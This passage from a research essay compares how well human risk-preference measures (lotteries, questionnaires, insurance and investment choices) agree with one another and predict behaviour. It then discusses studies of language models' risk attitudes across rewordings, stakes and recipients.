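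The two large studies from Basel and Berlin both corrected for measurement error, and the measures still disagreed. Pedroni and colleagues found the overall pattern largely unchanged. In the data of Frey and colleagues, correlations rose, but the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained. A rough calculation from their averages shows why the correction made little difference. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.46, an observed correlation of 0.08 rises to only 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17.

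Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, and they take this as a sign that poor reliability isn't the main cause of the disagreement. The argument is weaker than it looks, because if every measure were equally unreliable, reliability would explain none of the differences between pairs but would still lower every correlation. Their own averages suggest that unreliability has a large effect among tasks, since correcting the average correlation of 0.20 for the average reliability of 0.25 raises it to 0.80.

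That figure is almost certainly too high. People often do several tasks in one sitting, so a passing mood can raise the correlation between tasks without making either more reliable over time. Corrections also become erratic when reliability is low, which is why Frey and colleagues follow a rule of thumb that both measures should have a reliability of at least 0.7. The same correction gives a much lower figure for a task and a questionnaire. With reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.61, an observed correlation of 0.1 rises to only about 0.26. Noise could therefore explain much of the disagreement among tasks, but it can't fully explain the gap between what people do in tasks and what they say about themselves.

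All these corrections also depend on the noise differing from one measurement to the next. If someone misreads the rules of the balloon game the same way twice, the correction doesn't remove that error, so it stays in the estimate of her risk attitude.

### Confused participants

The measures may disagree because many people don't understand the tasks. Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) make the boldest case for this in *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*. They surveyed 1,601 members of the Dutch construction workers' pension fund, with an average age of 59, about hypothetical pensions of realistic size. The first task offered a menu of four pensions, from a nearly certain €2,050 or €1,970 a month to a gamble between €3,200 and €1,100. The second asked for five choices in a row between a safer and a riskier pension, with the options depending on earlier answers. In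 the third, members divided €10,000 between a payment next year and a larger one five or ten years later.

The median values of g, the parameter for constant relative risk aversion, were 3.11, 5.55 and 0.23 in the three tasks. Holt and Laury's "stay in bed" label begins at 1.37. The menu and the series of choices correlated at 0.46, but each correlated at only 0.01 with the third task. The researchers also counted a person as stable if the g from the menu was compatible with the g from each of the other tasks, and only 133 people (8%) met this criterion.

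Goossens and colleagues simulated 10,000 virtual members who each had a fixed g. When these members answered according to their g, nearly all of them passed the test of stability, so the coarseness of the tasks can't explain the real members' failures. When half of the answers were random, the simulated rankings were about as inconsistent as the real ones. On the other test, the real members' results fell between those of the simulations with half random and all random answers. The researchers conclude that a large share of people may be confused or not know what they want.

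The fit shows that random answering could produce this much disagreement, but not that it did, because members who answered each task thoughtfully but by a different rule would look much the same. The median answer for all three tasks was that members were "sure" of their choices, and results were almost identical without the fastest respondents, who were the most likely to be clicking at random. The third task is also a problem because it contains no gamble. Both of its payments are certain, and the researchers infer g from how evenly people spread money over time, but someone might want a steady income and still enjoy a bet. The two tasks that do involve gambles agreed with each other better than any pair in the Basel and Berlin data.

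Confusion does distort scores, though, and random answers don't reliably produce a risk-neutral score. In the simulation by Goossens and colleagues, people who answered at random had median g values of 3.11 and 2.88 in the first two tasks, which would make them look very cautious, and 0.05 in the third, which would make them look neutral. By contrast, according to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a 2022 meta-analysis, researchers often mistake random choices for risk seeking in most risk-taking tasks. The direction of the bias depends on which options a task offers.

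There is less evidence that confusion makes the same person differ between tasks. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students practise with dice for 24 rounds between two paid choices. Students who made mistakes recording their practice results on a price list tended to choose more cautiously afterwards. This did not happen with a simpler menu of gambles. Holzmeister and Stefan, by contrast, tested their students' numeracy and understanding of each task, and neither was clearly related to how consistent the students were.

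People might also understand the tasks but not care about them, because the sums are small. But Frey and colleagues point out that people earn nothing for answering questionnaires, yet questionnaires agree with one another much better than the tasks do.

### Taking different risks on purpose

The best evidence that variation between tasks can be deliberate comes from Holzmeister and Stefan's experiment, in which students seemed to know when they were taking more risk. The four tasks were a certainty-equivalent ladder, Holt and Laury's list, a menu of six lotteries, and a game in which players collect boxes worth 50 cents each until they choose to stop, knowing that one box in a hundred contains a bomb that wipes out their winnings. A risk-neutral player would expect to earn about €12 in each task.

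Average g was 0.84 on the ladder, 0.63 in the bomb game, 0.60 on Holt and Laury's list and 0.39 on the menu. The students' ratings of how risky their choices were formed almost a mirror image of these averages. A single g could explain both choices in an average of 2.8 of the 6 pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 for simulated people who chose at random. But for simulated people whose answer to each task came from a separate draw of the real students' answers, the average was about the same as for the students.

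Holzmeister and Stefan are right that this is hard to explain by a fixed attitude and random slips, because someone who slipped without noticing would rate all of her choices as equally risky. However, the students gave their ratings just after choosing, with the choice still on the screen, so they could have inferred the riskiness from what they had just picked. Even if they were aware of having taken a bigger risk, that would not answer the main question of why anyone would want more risk from a menu than from a ladder when both pay in euros and have the same average payoff.

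### Different strategies

One explanation is that people decide differently in each task. A menu of gambles makes the best and worst outcomes easy to compare. A price list encourages people to look for a place to switch between options, and a balloon game encourages them to set a target number of pumps. Slovic suggested a similar explanation in the 1960s, and economists have since documented preference reversals, in which people choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other.

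Pedroni and colleagues tested the idea on three of their tasks. For each person and task, they asked which of three models best described the choices: expected utility, prospect theory, or choosing without regard to the payoffs and odds. Prospect theory was the best model for 81% of people on the long price list, 36% on the adaptive lotteries and 55% in the card game. Only 17% of people had the same best model in all three tasks. If a person's best model in one task were unrelated to their best model in the others, prospect theory alone would be best in all three for 0.81 × 0.36 × 0.55, or 16%, of people. So people do not seem to fall into fixed types, each described by one model. The 17% with the same best model throughout were no more consistent in their risk-taking than everyone else.

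People's strategies probably explain some of the disagreement between measures, but this test can't cleanly separate strategy from confusion. In the card game, the third model fit 36% of people best. There, it describes a player who turns over each next card with a fixed probability, whatever the stakes. Such a player could have lost track of the rules or could be using a crude strategy that works well enough.

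### Whether there is one preference to measure

Pedroni and colleagues suggest, more radically, that people may construct a preference when asked, from whatever the task makes prominent, rather than draw on a stored attitude. On this account, better measurement wouldn't help much, because each task partly creates the preference it measures.

The six-task study doesn't rule out the existence of risk preference. All the correlations between its tasks were positive, which would be odd if the tasks had nothing in common. The general factor R is the main evidence that risk preference does exist, though what R represents is open to dispute. A factor summarises correlations and doesn't identify their cause, so R might be an attitude that drives behavior or a stable self-image.

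In *How People Know Their Risk Preference* (2020), Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues studied what people base their self-image on by asking 3,493 people in Germany to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and explain the rating. People mostly recalled their own experiences, such as investments, house moves, operations and cycling in traffic. Among those who mentioned identifiable risks, 53% clearly described risks they had taken and only 2% described risks they had avoided. Readers who saw only these short accounts guessed the ratings better than chance, with a correlation of 0.27.

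This would explain why people's answers to different questionnaires agree with each other and stay stable over time. Different questions prompt people to recall the same memories, which don't change much in six months. People have few memories relevant to a lottery between €19.25 and 50 cents, so they have to work out an answer on the spot. They could then have a fairly stable attitude to the risks in their own lives but only improvised attitudes to laboratory gambles.

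### Which explanations could apply to a language model

Language models' answers also vary randomly, but averaging over repeated questions removes most of that variation. A model with fixed weights doesn't change between sessions, so retesting it after six months is of little use unless the company has changed the system while keeping its name. Errors that repeat, such as a fixed response to one phrase in the prompt, are harder to remove, as they are in people.

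Models can also get confused, for example by miscalculating an expected value or losing track of the rules halfway through a card game. A careless model that picked an option at random in every row of Holt and Laury's list would make five safe choices on average, which the scale labels "slightly risk averse". Experimenters can detect random answers by including choices with only one sensible answer, like the tenth row of that list.

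Task-specific strategies may be the most important explanation for models. A prompt that lists payoffs and probabilities encourages a calculation, while a story about a patient encourages the kind of advice that doctors give in the training text. A model that responded in these ways consistently could look risk neutral in one task and risk averse in the other. Differences in perceived risk could have the same effect, though researchers who ask a model to rate risks would need to check that the ratings predict its later choices.

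The explanation of why people's questionnaires agree does not apply to language models. A model has never had an operation or cycled in traffic, so it can't infer its risk attitude from risks it has taken in life. Its answers to DOSPERT have to come from its training and instructions. Those answers might still agree with each other, for instance because the company trained the model to describe itself as careful, but that agreement would not show that the model had behaved carefully anywhere. Explanations based on boredom and small prizes don't apply either, at least not as they do to a student eight hours into a day of tests.

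The idea that people form preferences only when asked about them could also apply to models. Researchers can test it more easily in models, because they can train or steer a model's caution in ways they can't with a person's.

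## Do lottery choices predict people's insurance, investment and health decisions?

Laboratory tasks that give conflicting results could still be useful if some of them predicted what people do with their own money and health. To find out, some researchers compare a person's real decisions with each other, such as her choices of health plan and retirement investments. Others give people lotteries or questionnaires and compare the results with their behavior in daily life.

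### Six choices by the same employees

In 2004 the aluminum company Alcoa offered many of its American employees new benefits, so most of them had to choose their insurance again. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) compared six choices made by 12,752 of these employees. Five were about insurance for health, prescription drugs, dental care, and wages lost to short-term and long-term disability. The sixth was how much of their 401(k) retirement contributions to put into the two safest of 13 funds.

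The options in each insurance line differed almost only in how much financial risk the employee kept. For example, the deductible on family health plans (the part of the bills that the insured person pays first) ranged from zero to $3,000. The researchers could therefore rank employees by caution in each line without assuming any utility curve.

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation | Chance that the more cautious of two employees in one choice is also the more cautious in the other |
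|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 | 71% |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 | 64% |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 | 58% |
| Health and 401(k) | 0.06 | 52% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes caution follows a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average correlation over all 15 pairs was 0.19. The 401(k) choice had by far the weakest correlations, ranging from 0.03 to 0.06 with the five insurance choices.

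Einav and colleagues argue that an average correlation of 0.19 is stronger than it looks. As a benchmark, they used what an employer could predict from age, sex, race, pay, length of service, type of job and whether the employee was insuring a family. These characteristics explained about 4% of the variation in choice of health plan, while the employee's other five choices explained 23%. Without the drug plan, the most closely related choice, the other four still explained 8%. For the 401(k), the employee characteristics explained 4% of the variation and the insurance choices only 0.4%.

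Coarse menus also lower the correlations. Suppose 100 people each have one fixed risk attitude. Dental cover is so cheap that everyone except the boldest person buys it, and disability cover is so expensive that only the most cautious person does. The correlation between the two choices is then about 0.01, even though everyone is consistent. Even within health insurance, employees' choices in 2003 and 2004 correlated at only 0.20 when their company redesigned the plans between those years.

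I'm less sure that the insurance correlations measure risk attitudes alone. Employees made all five choices on one worksheet during the same enrolment period, and 26% of them took the safest option every time, compared with the 11% or so expected if the choices were unrelated. These employees may have weighed the risks carefully, or they may have ticked the box for the most cover out of habit. Sicker employees might also want more of every kind of health cover, but when Einav and colleagues adjusted for predicted and actual claims, the correlations fell only slightly. Removing employees who might have accepted the default options also made little difference.

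The 401(k) decision differed from the insurance decisions in format and timing as well as subject, which could have weakened its correlations with them. Timing doesn't seem to be the reason, because new employees, who had made all six decisions recently, showed the same gap in correlations. The gap also remained when the researchers compared employees with similar amounts of housing wealth. The correlation between health insurance and 401(k) choices was somewhat stronger among employees who earned more or who adjusted their investments during the year, but it was still only about 0.08 in these groups.

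### Rankings and levels

These correlations measure whether people who are more cautious than others in one kind of choice are also more cautious than others in another. Einav and colleagues also tested whether a single level of risk aversion could explain all six of an employee's choices. Each choice fits a range of levels, and they counted an employee as consistent if the six ranges overlapped. For each type of choice, they allowed an adjustment to how heavily people weigh possible costs, which was the same for every employee. About 30% of employees were consistent under the adjustments that maximized that share.

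Without the adjustments, the share fell to 5% or 8% (the paper gives both figures). About 5% of employees chose the safest option all six times, which is always consistent with a high enough level of risk aversion, so hardly anyone else's choices fitted a single level. Allowing an adjustment for the 401(k) alone raised the share to 28%, which suggests that most of the mismatch in levels was between insurance and investment.

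People's level of risk aversion can also differ between two kinds of insurance. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, tested whether one utility curve could explain the deductibles a household chose for its car and its home. They estimated each household's chance of a claim, assumed the household knew this chance, and calculated which degrees of risk aversion would lead it to choose each deductible. They rejected the hypothesis that households have a single stable risk attitude, and found that many were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars. The result held under several alternative assumptions.

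In a hypothetical example of the test, a household has a 5% chance of a claim on each of its car and home policies. It can lower either deductible from $500 to $250, which saves an average of 5% of $250, or $12.50. The household refuses to pay $30 for the lower deductible on its car. If its utility curve has constant absolute risk aversion, the risk-aversion parameter a must be below about 0.0025 per dollar. But it pays $45 for the same reduction on its home, which requires an a above about 0.0037, so no single curve of this kind fits both choices.

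The conclusion depends on how likely the household thinks a claim is. If it puts the chance of a claim on its home at 10%, paying the $45 only requires an a above about 0.0018, and a value of 0.002 explains both decisions. A household that overestimates its chance of a home claim would therefore seem especially averse to risks at home. The households in Barseghyan and colleagues' study may have had a different attitude to each risk or misjudged one of them, and it is hard to tell which from deductible choices alone.

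The ranking of people by how cautious they are can also change with the size of the stakes. *Different Contexts* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) compared households' deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with their limits in two kinds of liability insurance. A limit is the most the insurer will pay, so it matters when someone sues for a very large sum. The ranking of households was stable across choices with similar stakes, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. The result fits Rabin's suggestion that caution over small sums has little to do with the declining value of extra wealth. If he is right, the people who most hate losing $250 need not be those who most fear ruin.

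### Perceived risks and benefits

Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz studied the role of beliefs more directly in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale* (2002), which introduced the original version of DOSPERT. Their respondents were not consistently bold or consistently cautious across domains such as money, health and recreation. The researchers argued that much of the difference came from how risky and how rewarding people thought the activities were. They separated these beliefs from attitudes with a simple equation:

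likelihood of doing it = (a × expected benefit) + (b × perceived risk) + c

Here b is the person's attitude to perceived risk, and it is negative for someone who avoids risk. (This a is unrelated to the one in the utility curve.) Suppose a woman has a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = 0. She is an experienced climber who rates climbing 6 for benefit and 2 for risk, which gives a likelihood of 5. She rates buying shares 4 for benefit and 6 for risk, which gives a likelihood of 1. She appears to seek risk when climbing and avoid it when investing, but she weighs benefits and risks in the same way both times.

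The differences between domains in Weber, Blais and Betz's data were mostly in how risky people thought the activities were. Their attitude to a given amount of perceived risk varied less. I find this description convincing, but the direction of cause is less clear. Someone who loves climbing may tell herself that it is safe, in which case her choice produces the rating. To predict from b whether she will buy shares, we also need to know how risky she thinks shares are, which a lottery with stated odds can't measure.

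### Testing laboratory measures against real behavior

Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, ran a demanding test of lotteries on 1,122 members of a Dutch survey panel with an average age of 51. Each person took one of five measures:

- a pair of questions about willingness to take risks, in general and with money
- an investment of up to €8 in a gamble that returned two and a half times the stake half the time and otherwise nothing
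- a choice of one lottery out of six
- Holt and Laury's list
- two longer price lists designed for prospect theory

Everyone then made three more decisions in the laboratory, this time with realistic descriptions. They divided €100 among three projects, bought insurance against a 10% chance of losing €10, and chose between fixed and variable interest on a mortgage. Nearly all the measures predicted the investment decision to some extent, and most also predicted the mortgage decision. Only Holt and Laury's list predicted the insurance decision. The longer price lists, which draw most heavily on theory, were the worst predictors overall.

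The researchers also had data on six real behaviors: savings, the share of money in risky investments, ownership of investment property, financial insurance such as annuities, a voluntary deductible on health insurance, and self-employment. They tested each measure, counting the two questions separately, against each behavior, for 36 tests in total. None was statistically significant even at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce three or four significant results on average.

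However, only 203 to 250 people completed each measure, and many of them did not report their savings or investments. With 200 people, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2 at the usual 5% level, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Charness and colleagues therefore pooled the results of the four paid tasks. A person whose score was one standard deviation higher differed by only about 0.04 standard deviations in savings and 0.03 in the share of risky investments. A larger study might find a relationship between paid tasks and these behaviors, but the relationship would probably be too weak to help predict what an individual does.

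Other studies have had mixed results, especially on health. Charness and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who were cautious on Holt and Laury's list smoked and drank less and wore seat belts more often. But Sutter and colleagues (2013) found that risk aversion in children and adolescents was related to body mass index but not to smoking, drinking, saving or conduct at school. Galizzi and colleagues (2016) gave 661 people in Britain several measures of risk attitude, none of which predicted smoking or eating junk food.

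Paid tasks seem to predict real decisions somewhat better when those decisions are also about money. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, used two choice tasks to estimate people's risk aversion, their patience and how they distort probabilities. The estimates were reliable and very stable over time. They correlated well with the financial decisions that people reported, but were largely uncorrelated with decisions in other important areas of life. Noise in the tasks can't easily explain this difference, because the same estimates correlated well with financial decisions. The real decisions were self-reported, though, and official records would be better evidence.

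### One question about yourself

The main alternative to these tasks is a single survey question that takes a few seconds to answer. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2011) asked people in a large German survey to rate from 0 to 10 how prepared they generally were to take risks. The answers were related to owning shares, playing sport, being self-employed and smoking. According to Einav and colleagues, the answers explained only a small part of people's behavior but compared well with other predictors.

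Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, compared this question with paid tasks among 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people, a much larger sample than Charness and colleagues had. In a survey in May and June 2020, everyone answered the general question and similar ones about health, finances and careers, and did four paid tasks: three price lists and a task about dividing money between earlier and later payments. The researchers took data on most of the real behaviors, including savings, investments, debt and self-employment, from official registers. They also asked whether people were following COVID-19 advice on social distancing and handwashing.

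Each of the four questions was significantly related to at least six of the seven behaviors, while no paid task was related to more than three. After correction for measurement error, someone who was one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks was 11 percentage points more likely to have investments. About 30% of the sample had investments, so this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.24. The paid tasks were only weakly related to the behaviors, and correcting for measurement error didn't change which relationships were significant. The researchers found little evidence that the tasks predicted behavior poorly because they were hard to understand.

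Charness and colleagues had found no relationship using the same general question in the same country, most likely because only 250 of their participants answered it. Their main analysis also split the ratings into two groups, above 5 and 5 or below, which discards information. I therefore put more weight on the larger study.

Arslan and colleagues found that people often answer the questions by remembering what they have done, which makes the questions' success at predicting behavior less impressive. A man who owns shares may rate himself as willing to take financial risks because he owns shares. Using official records of his investments avoids misreporting but doesn't remove this circularity. A stricter test would use the ratings to predict decisions that people have not yet faced.

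Lottery choices can also fail to predict important decisions because people often don't make those decisions alone. Charness and colleagues point out that households choose houses and pensions together and copy people they consider successful, and that 56% of American households take advice from professionals. A husband's lottery score may therefore measure his own risk attitude reasonably well but predict little about the pension he and his wife chose.

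### The human benchmark

For people, a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between two closely related real decisions is a good result. The correlation is normally about 0.2 between choices of different kinds of insurance, and less than 0.1 between insurance and investment choices. Choices in paid lotteries usually correlate with real behavior at the bottom of this range. If a language model's risk score had a correlation of 0.3 with its pension advice, it would predict better than most human lottery scores, but would still leave 91% of the variation unexplained.

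For language models, the equivalent of Einav and colleagues' demographic baseline would be cheap facts such as which company made the model and when.

Studies of six or nine models are far too small to test, by the standard of human studies, whether the models that are more risk averse in one domain are also more risk averse in another. It is easier to test whether a single model's level of risk aversion stays the same, since a researcher can ask it hundreds of questions in each domain. But the evidence from human insurance choices gives little reason to expect that it will. People who are more cautious than their colleagues about one kind of cover tend to be more cautious about similar kinds, but the degree of risk aversion that explains one of a person's choices often fails to explain another.

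## Repeating, rewording and rescaling a single gamble

The simplest way to test whether a model's caution is stable is to offer it the same gamble many times, changing one thing at a time. Mikaelson and colleagues did this with their even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, varying the wording, who would receive the tokens and what the tokens would buy. In a similar experiment with dollars, they varied the size of the prizes.

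### Changing the wording

In the stability experiment, every version of the prompt set the gamble against the same eleven sure amounts, with 50 repeats of each. The versions differed in six ways:

- the answer format (multiple choice, free text or JSON, a standard format for data)
- which option came first
- whether the eleven offers appeared together or in separate prompts
- whether the prompt asked the model to explain its thinking before answering
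- the phrasing, in 37 versions with the same information
- an extra sentence, in 31 versions, one of which added nothing

The rephrasings included a table instead of plain lines, and instructions in the style of a contract, a drill sergeant or a detective novel. The extra sentences stated, for example, that most people take the certain amount, that a poker group would see the model's answer, or that the Atlantic Ocean is slowly widening.

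Some of these sentences are more relevant than the one about the Atlantic. One says that the tokens convert to compute credits for the model, and another says that a charity will receive a donation in proportion to them. A chooser with a coherent attitude to risk could reasonably respond to either. Mikaelson and colleagues treat a very similar change, in which tokens determine the model's share of processors, as a test of consistency rather than stability.

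They measured stability in two ways. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same, which they estimated by simulating 2,000 sets of answers from the observed choice rates. Perturbation stability is the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents across the versions of one feature, such as the two option orders. For the phrasings and extra sentences, they report the gap for only the closest 80% of results, so a few wordings could have changed a model's certainty equivalent a lot without affecting the reported gap.

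Four recent models took the full test without the request to explain their thinking, because several of them reason by default. The figures are in tokens.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Phrasing (80%) | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra sentence (80%) | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
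| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

These are deviations, so a higher number means a less stable model. Opus 5 was by far the least stable in the table, although the paper's text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others. Showing the model the eleven offers together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by almost 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the gamble's expected value.

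The other three models were very stable, though a zero in the table doesn't rule out small shifts. A model that switches cleanly between 9 and 10 tokens scores 9.5 whether it values the gamble at 9.1 or 9.9. Unanimous choices can also hide a change in how strongly a model favors an option. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examined Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option along with its choice. In one task, where both options had the same expected value, Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times. Yet describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains lowered the probability it gave the risky option by about 11 percentage points on average.

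### Fifteen OpenAI models

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes. They used only the first four kinds of change on these models. Stability mostly improved from one generation to the next, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones.

The models also became more risk neutral. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had an average certainty equivalent of 7.57, compared with 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily. The "nano" models fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, while the "mini" models rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutral.

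The researchers call the score of 10.02 risk seeking, but a neutral model that broke ties at random would score 10. Always breaking ties the same way would give 9.5 or 10.5, depending on the direction. Most recent models seem to take the sure amount in a tie. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 choose between options with equal expected value, and both took the risk-free one every time. This preference for safety is very weak, since it gives up no expected value, but it can shift the score by a whole token.

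### Do stable models calculate expected value?

Stability and risk neutrality rose together, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both have the same cause. Newer models may increasingly answer by calculating each option's expected value and choosing the higher one. Rewording the question wouldn't change the result of that calculation, though it might change a judgment. If newer models do answer this way, their stability comes from the procedure they use, and we can infer little from it about any deeper attitude to risk.

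Their first piece of evidence comes from the older OpenAI models, whose answers were closer to neutral when they explained their thinking first and when the eleven offers appeared together. The researchers argue that both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare. This is plausible for explaining first, but the joint list could produce the same result for another reason. The sure amounts run from 5 to 15, so 10 is both the expected value and the middle of the list, and a model that switched from the gamble to the sure amount in the middle would look neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues say in their appendix that they present offers one at a time to stop models from using the range as a reference. A list from 5 to 25 tokens, with its middle at 15, would separate the two explanations.

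Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) provide better support in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models choices based on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, described outcomes as gains or losses, and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. The models fell into two groups. Leading reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems before answering, made choices that correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a perfect maximiser of expected value. Order and framing hardly affected them. Conversational models' choices correlated with the maximiser's at less than 0.5, and order and framing affected them strongly. Comparisons between versions of the same open model, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical variant, suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference.

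Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which makes the expected value harder to work out. The conversational models moved much further from expected value, while the leading reasoning models moved only moderately, which fits the hypothesis well. The results for explanations fit less neatly, because asking for mathematics often left models further from expected value than asking for one sentence. However, the researchers didn't separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it, and an explanation given afterwards can't affect the choice.

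Knowing the expected value isn't enough to make a model risk neutral. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios by producing a single token, which left no room for written reasoning. The prompt stated each portfolio's expected return, so the models didn't have to calculate it. All twelve were risk averse, and several favored one label over the other even when the portfolios were identical. The hypothesis predicts roughly this result for models that can't work through the problem, but these models gave weight to risk even though they had the expected returns.

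Mikaelson and colleagues found something similar in their realistic scenarios. Older models usually calculated the expected value correctly but then based their choice on the story instead. Newer models seem to differ mainly in choosing according to the expected value.

A model can also be stable without maximising expected value. The researchers compared scenarios in which models were equally far from risk-neutral, with payoffs scaled so that 0 was the worst and 1 the best. In three scenarios where a low result triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.01 to 0.06. In three others, where a low result was just a lower number, rewording moved it by 0.15 to 0.24. This fits their suggestion that a model is stable whenever only one rule plausibly applies.

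This explanation is more convincing than one based on expected value alone, though there were only six scenarios. The contrast may also be overstated, because in some of the unstable scenarios most of the change came from adding a sentence that told the model its goal was to maximise the quantity in question. That sentence is relevant to the choice, since it specifies which rule to use.

### From $10 to $10 million

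The stakes experiment used dollars instead of tokens. Each gamble had an equal chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which rose in steps from $10 to $10 million. At the highest stakes, the model chose between a sure sum and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The researchers paired each gamble with 41 sure amounts, spaced at intervals of 2.5% of its expected value, again with 50 repeats.

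The paper reports results for six models. In the table below, a positive premium means caution, which is the opposite of the paper's sign convention. The last two columns give the value of g, the constant relative risk aversion parameter, that would produce each premium in a chooser with no other wealth.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | g at $10 | g at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
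| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | near 0% | near 0% | near 0 | near 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | near 0% | near 0% | near 0 | near 0 |

The worst prize was half the expected value, so no premium could exceed 50%, and Sonnet 5 went almost halfway to that maximum. On Holt and Laury's scale, it moved from "very risk averse" to "stay in bed". Llama and Qwen stayed within 4% of neutral at every level.

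Neither standard utility curve fits the four models whose caution rose. Constant relative risk aversion would keep the percentage premium flat, and constant absolute risk aversion would make it rise far too fast. With a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.04 per dollar, the premium is 5% at $10, as it is for Opus 5 and Gemini, but it rises to 33% at $100 and 48% at $1,000. The two models' premiums reached only 15% after a millionfold increase in the stakes.

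Holt and Laury had a similar problem with their human subjects, whose caution over real money rose with the stakes but not to absurd levels. They combined the two curves:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−g))) / a

When a is close to zero, this is constant relative risk aversion, and when g is zero, it is constant absolute risk aversion. Holt and Laury's best fit was g = 0.269 and a = 0.029. In the gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues used, that curve gives a premium of about 5% at $10, the same as for Opus 5 and Gemini, but the premium reaches 15% at an expected value of only about $180. Holt and Laury fitted the curve to prizes of up to $346.50, so we can't use it to predict what people would do with millions. Within the fitted range, though, people's caution rises much faster than the models' does.

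A premium that rises with the stakes can be consistent, because a chooser with savings should be nearly neutral about small sums. Someone with $100,000 and a g of 1 would have almost no premium at $10, about 1% at $10,000 and 13% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 0% to 8% could therefore reflect one steady attitude to wealth. The same explanation doesn't work for the other three models, which are cautious even about small sums. Anyone with ordinary savings and a sensible curve would be close to neutral at $10, and Rabin said the declining value of wealth can't explain this kind of caution.

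Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two other causes. The models may be reproducing the behavior of people in their training text, or their later training may have taught them to be more careful when more is at stake. Holt and Laury's subjects hardly changed their choices when imaginary prizes were multiplied by up to 90, which suggests that if the models are copying people, those people played for real money. This evidence is limited, though, because an effect as small as Opus 5's would be hard to detect with a list of ten choices. Its premium rose by an average of less than 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in stakes, or about 3 points over a 90-fold increase.

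The stakes experiment also limits the expected-value hypothesis, because the prompt stated each gamble's expected value and four capable models still chose a lower average payoff when the sums were large. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable and risk-neutral in the token gamble, but that result would have poorly predicted its choices with $10 million.

The two models that looked neutral at every stake may have done so because of the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, Llama never scored below 0.46 in the stakes experiment. In a separate set of plain dollar gambles, with expected values from $4 to $200, it scored between 0.31 and 0.36 at the extremes of spread when the expected value was $200. Qwen took every sure amount on the list when the gamble's worst prize was nothing. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was neutral when it chose tokens for itself but valued an even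 chance of $400 or nothing at only about $65. None of these three models took the rewording test, so their scores may depend heavily on the prompt.

### Who the tokens are for

Mikaelson and colleagues next told nine models that the tokens would go either to the model itself, to a human or to another AI. When choosing for someone else, the model had to estimate the recipient's preferences. Five models made reliably different choices depending on who would receive the tokens.

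| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The other four (Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) scored between 9.46 and 9.64 for every beneficiary.

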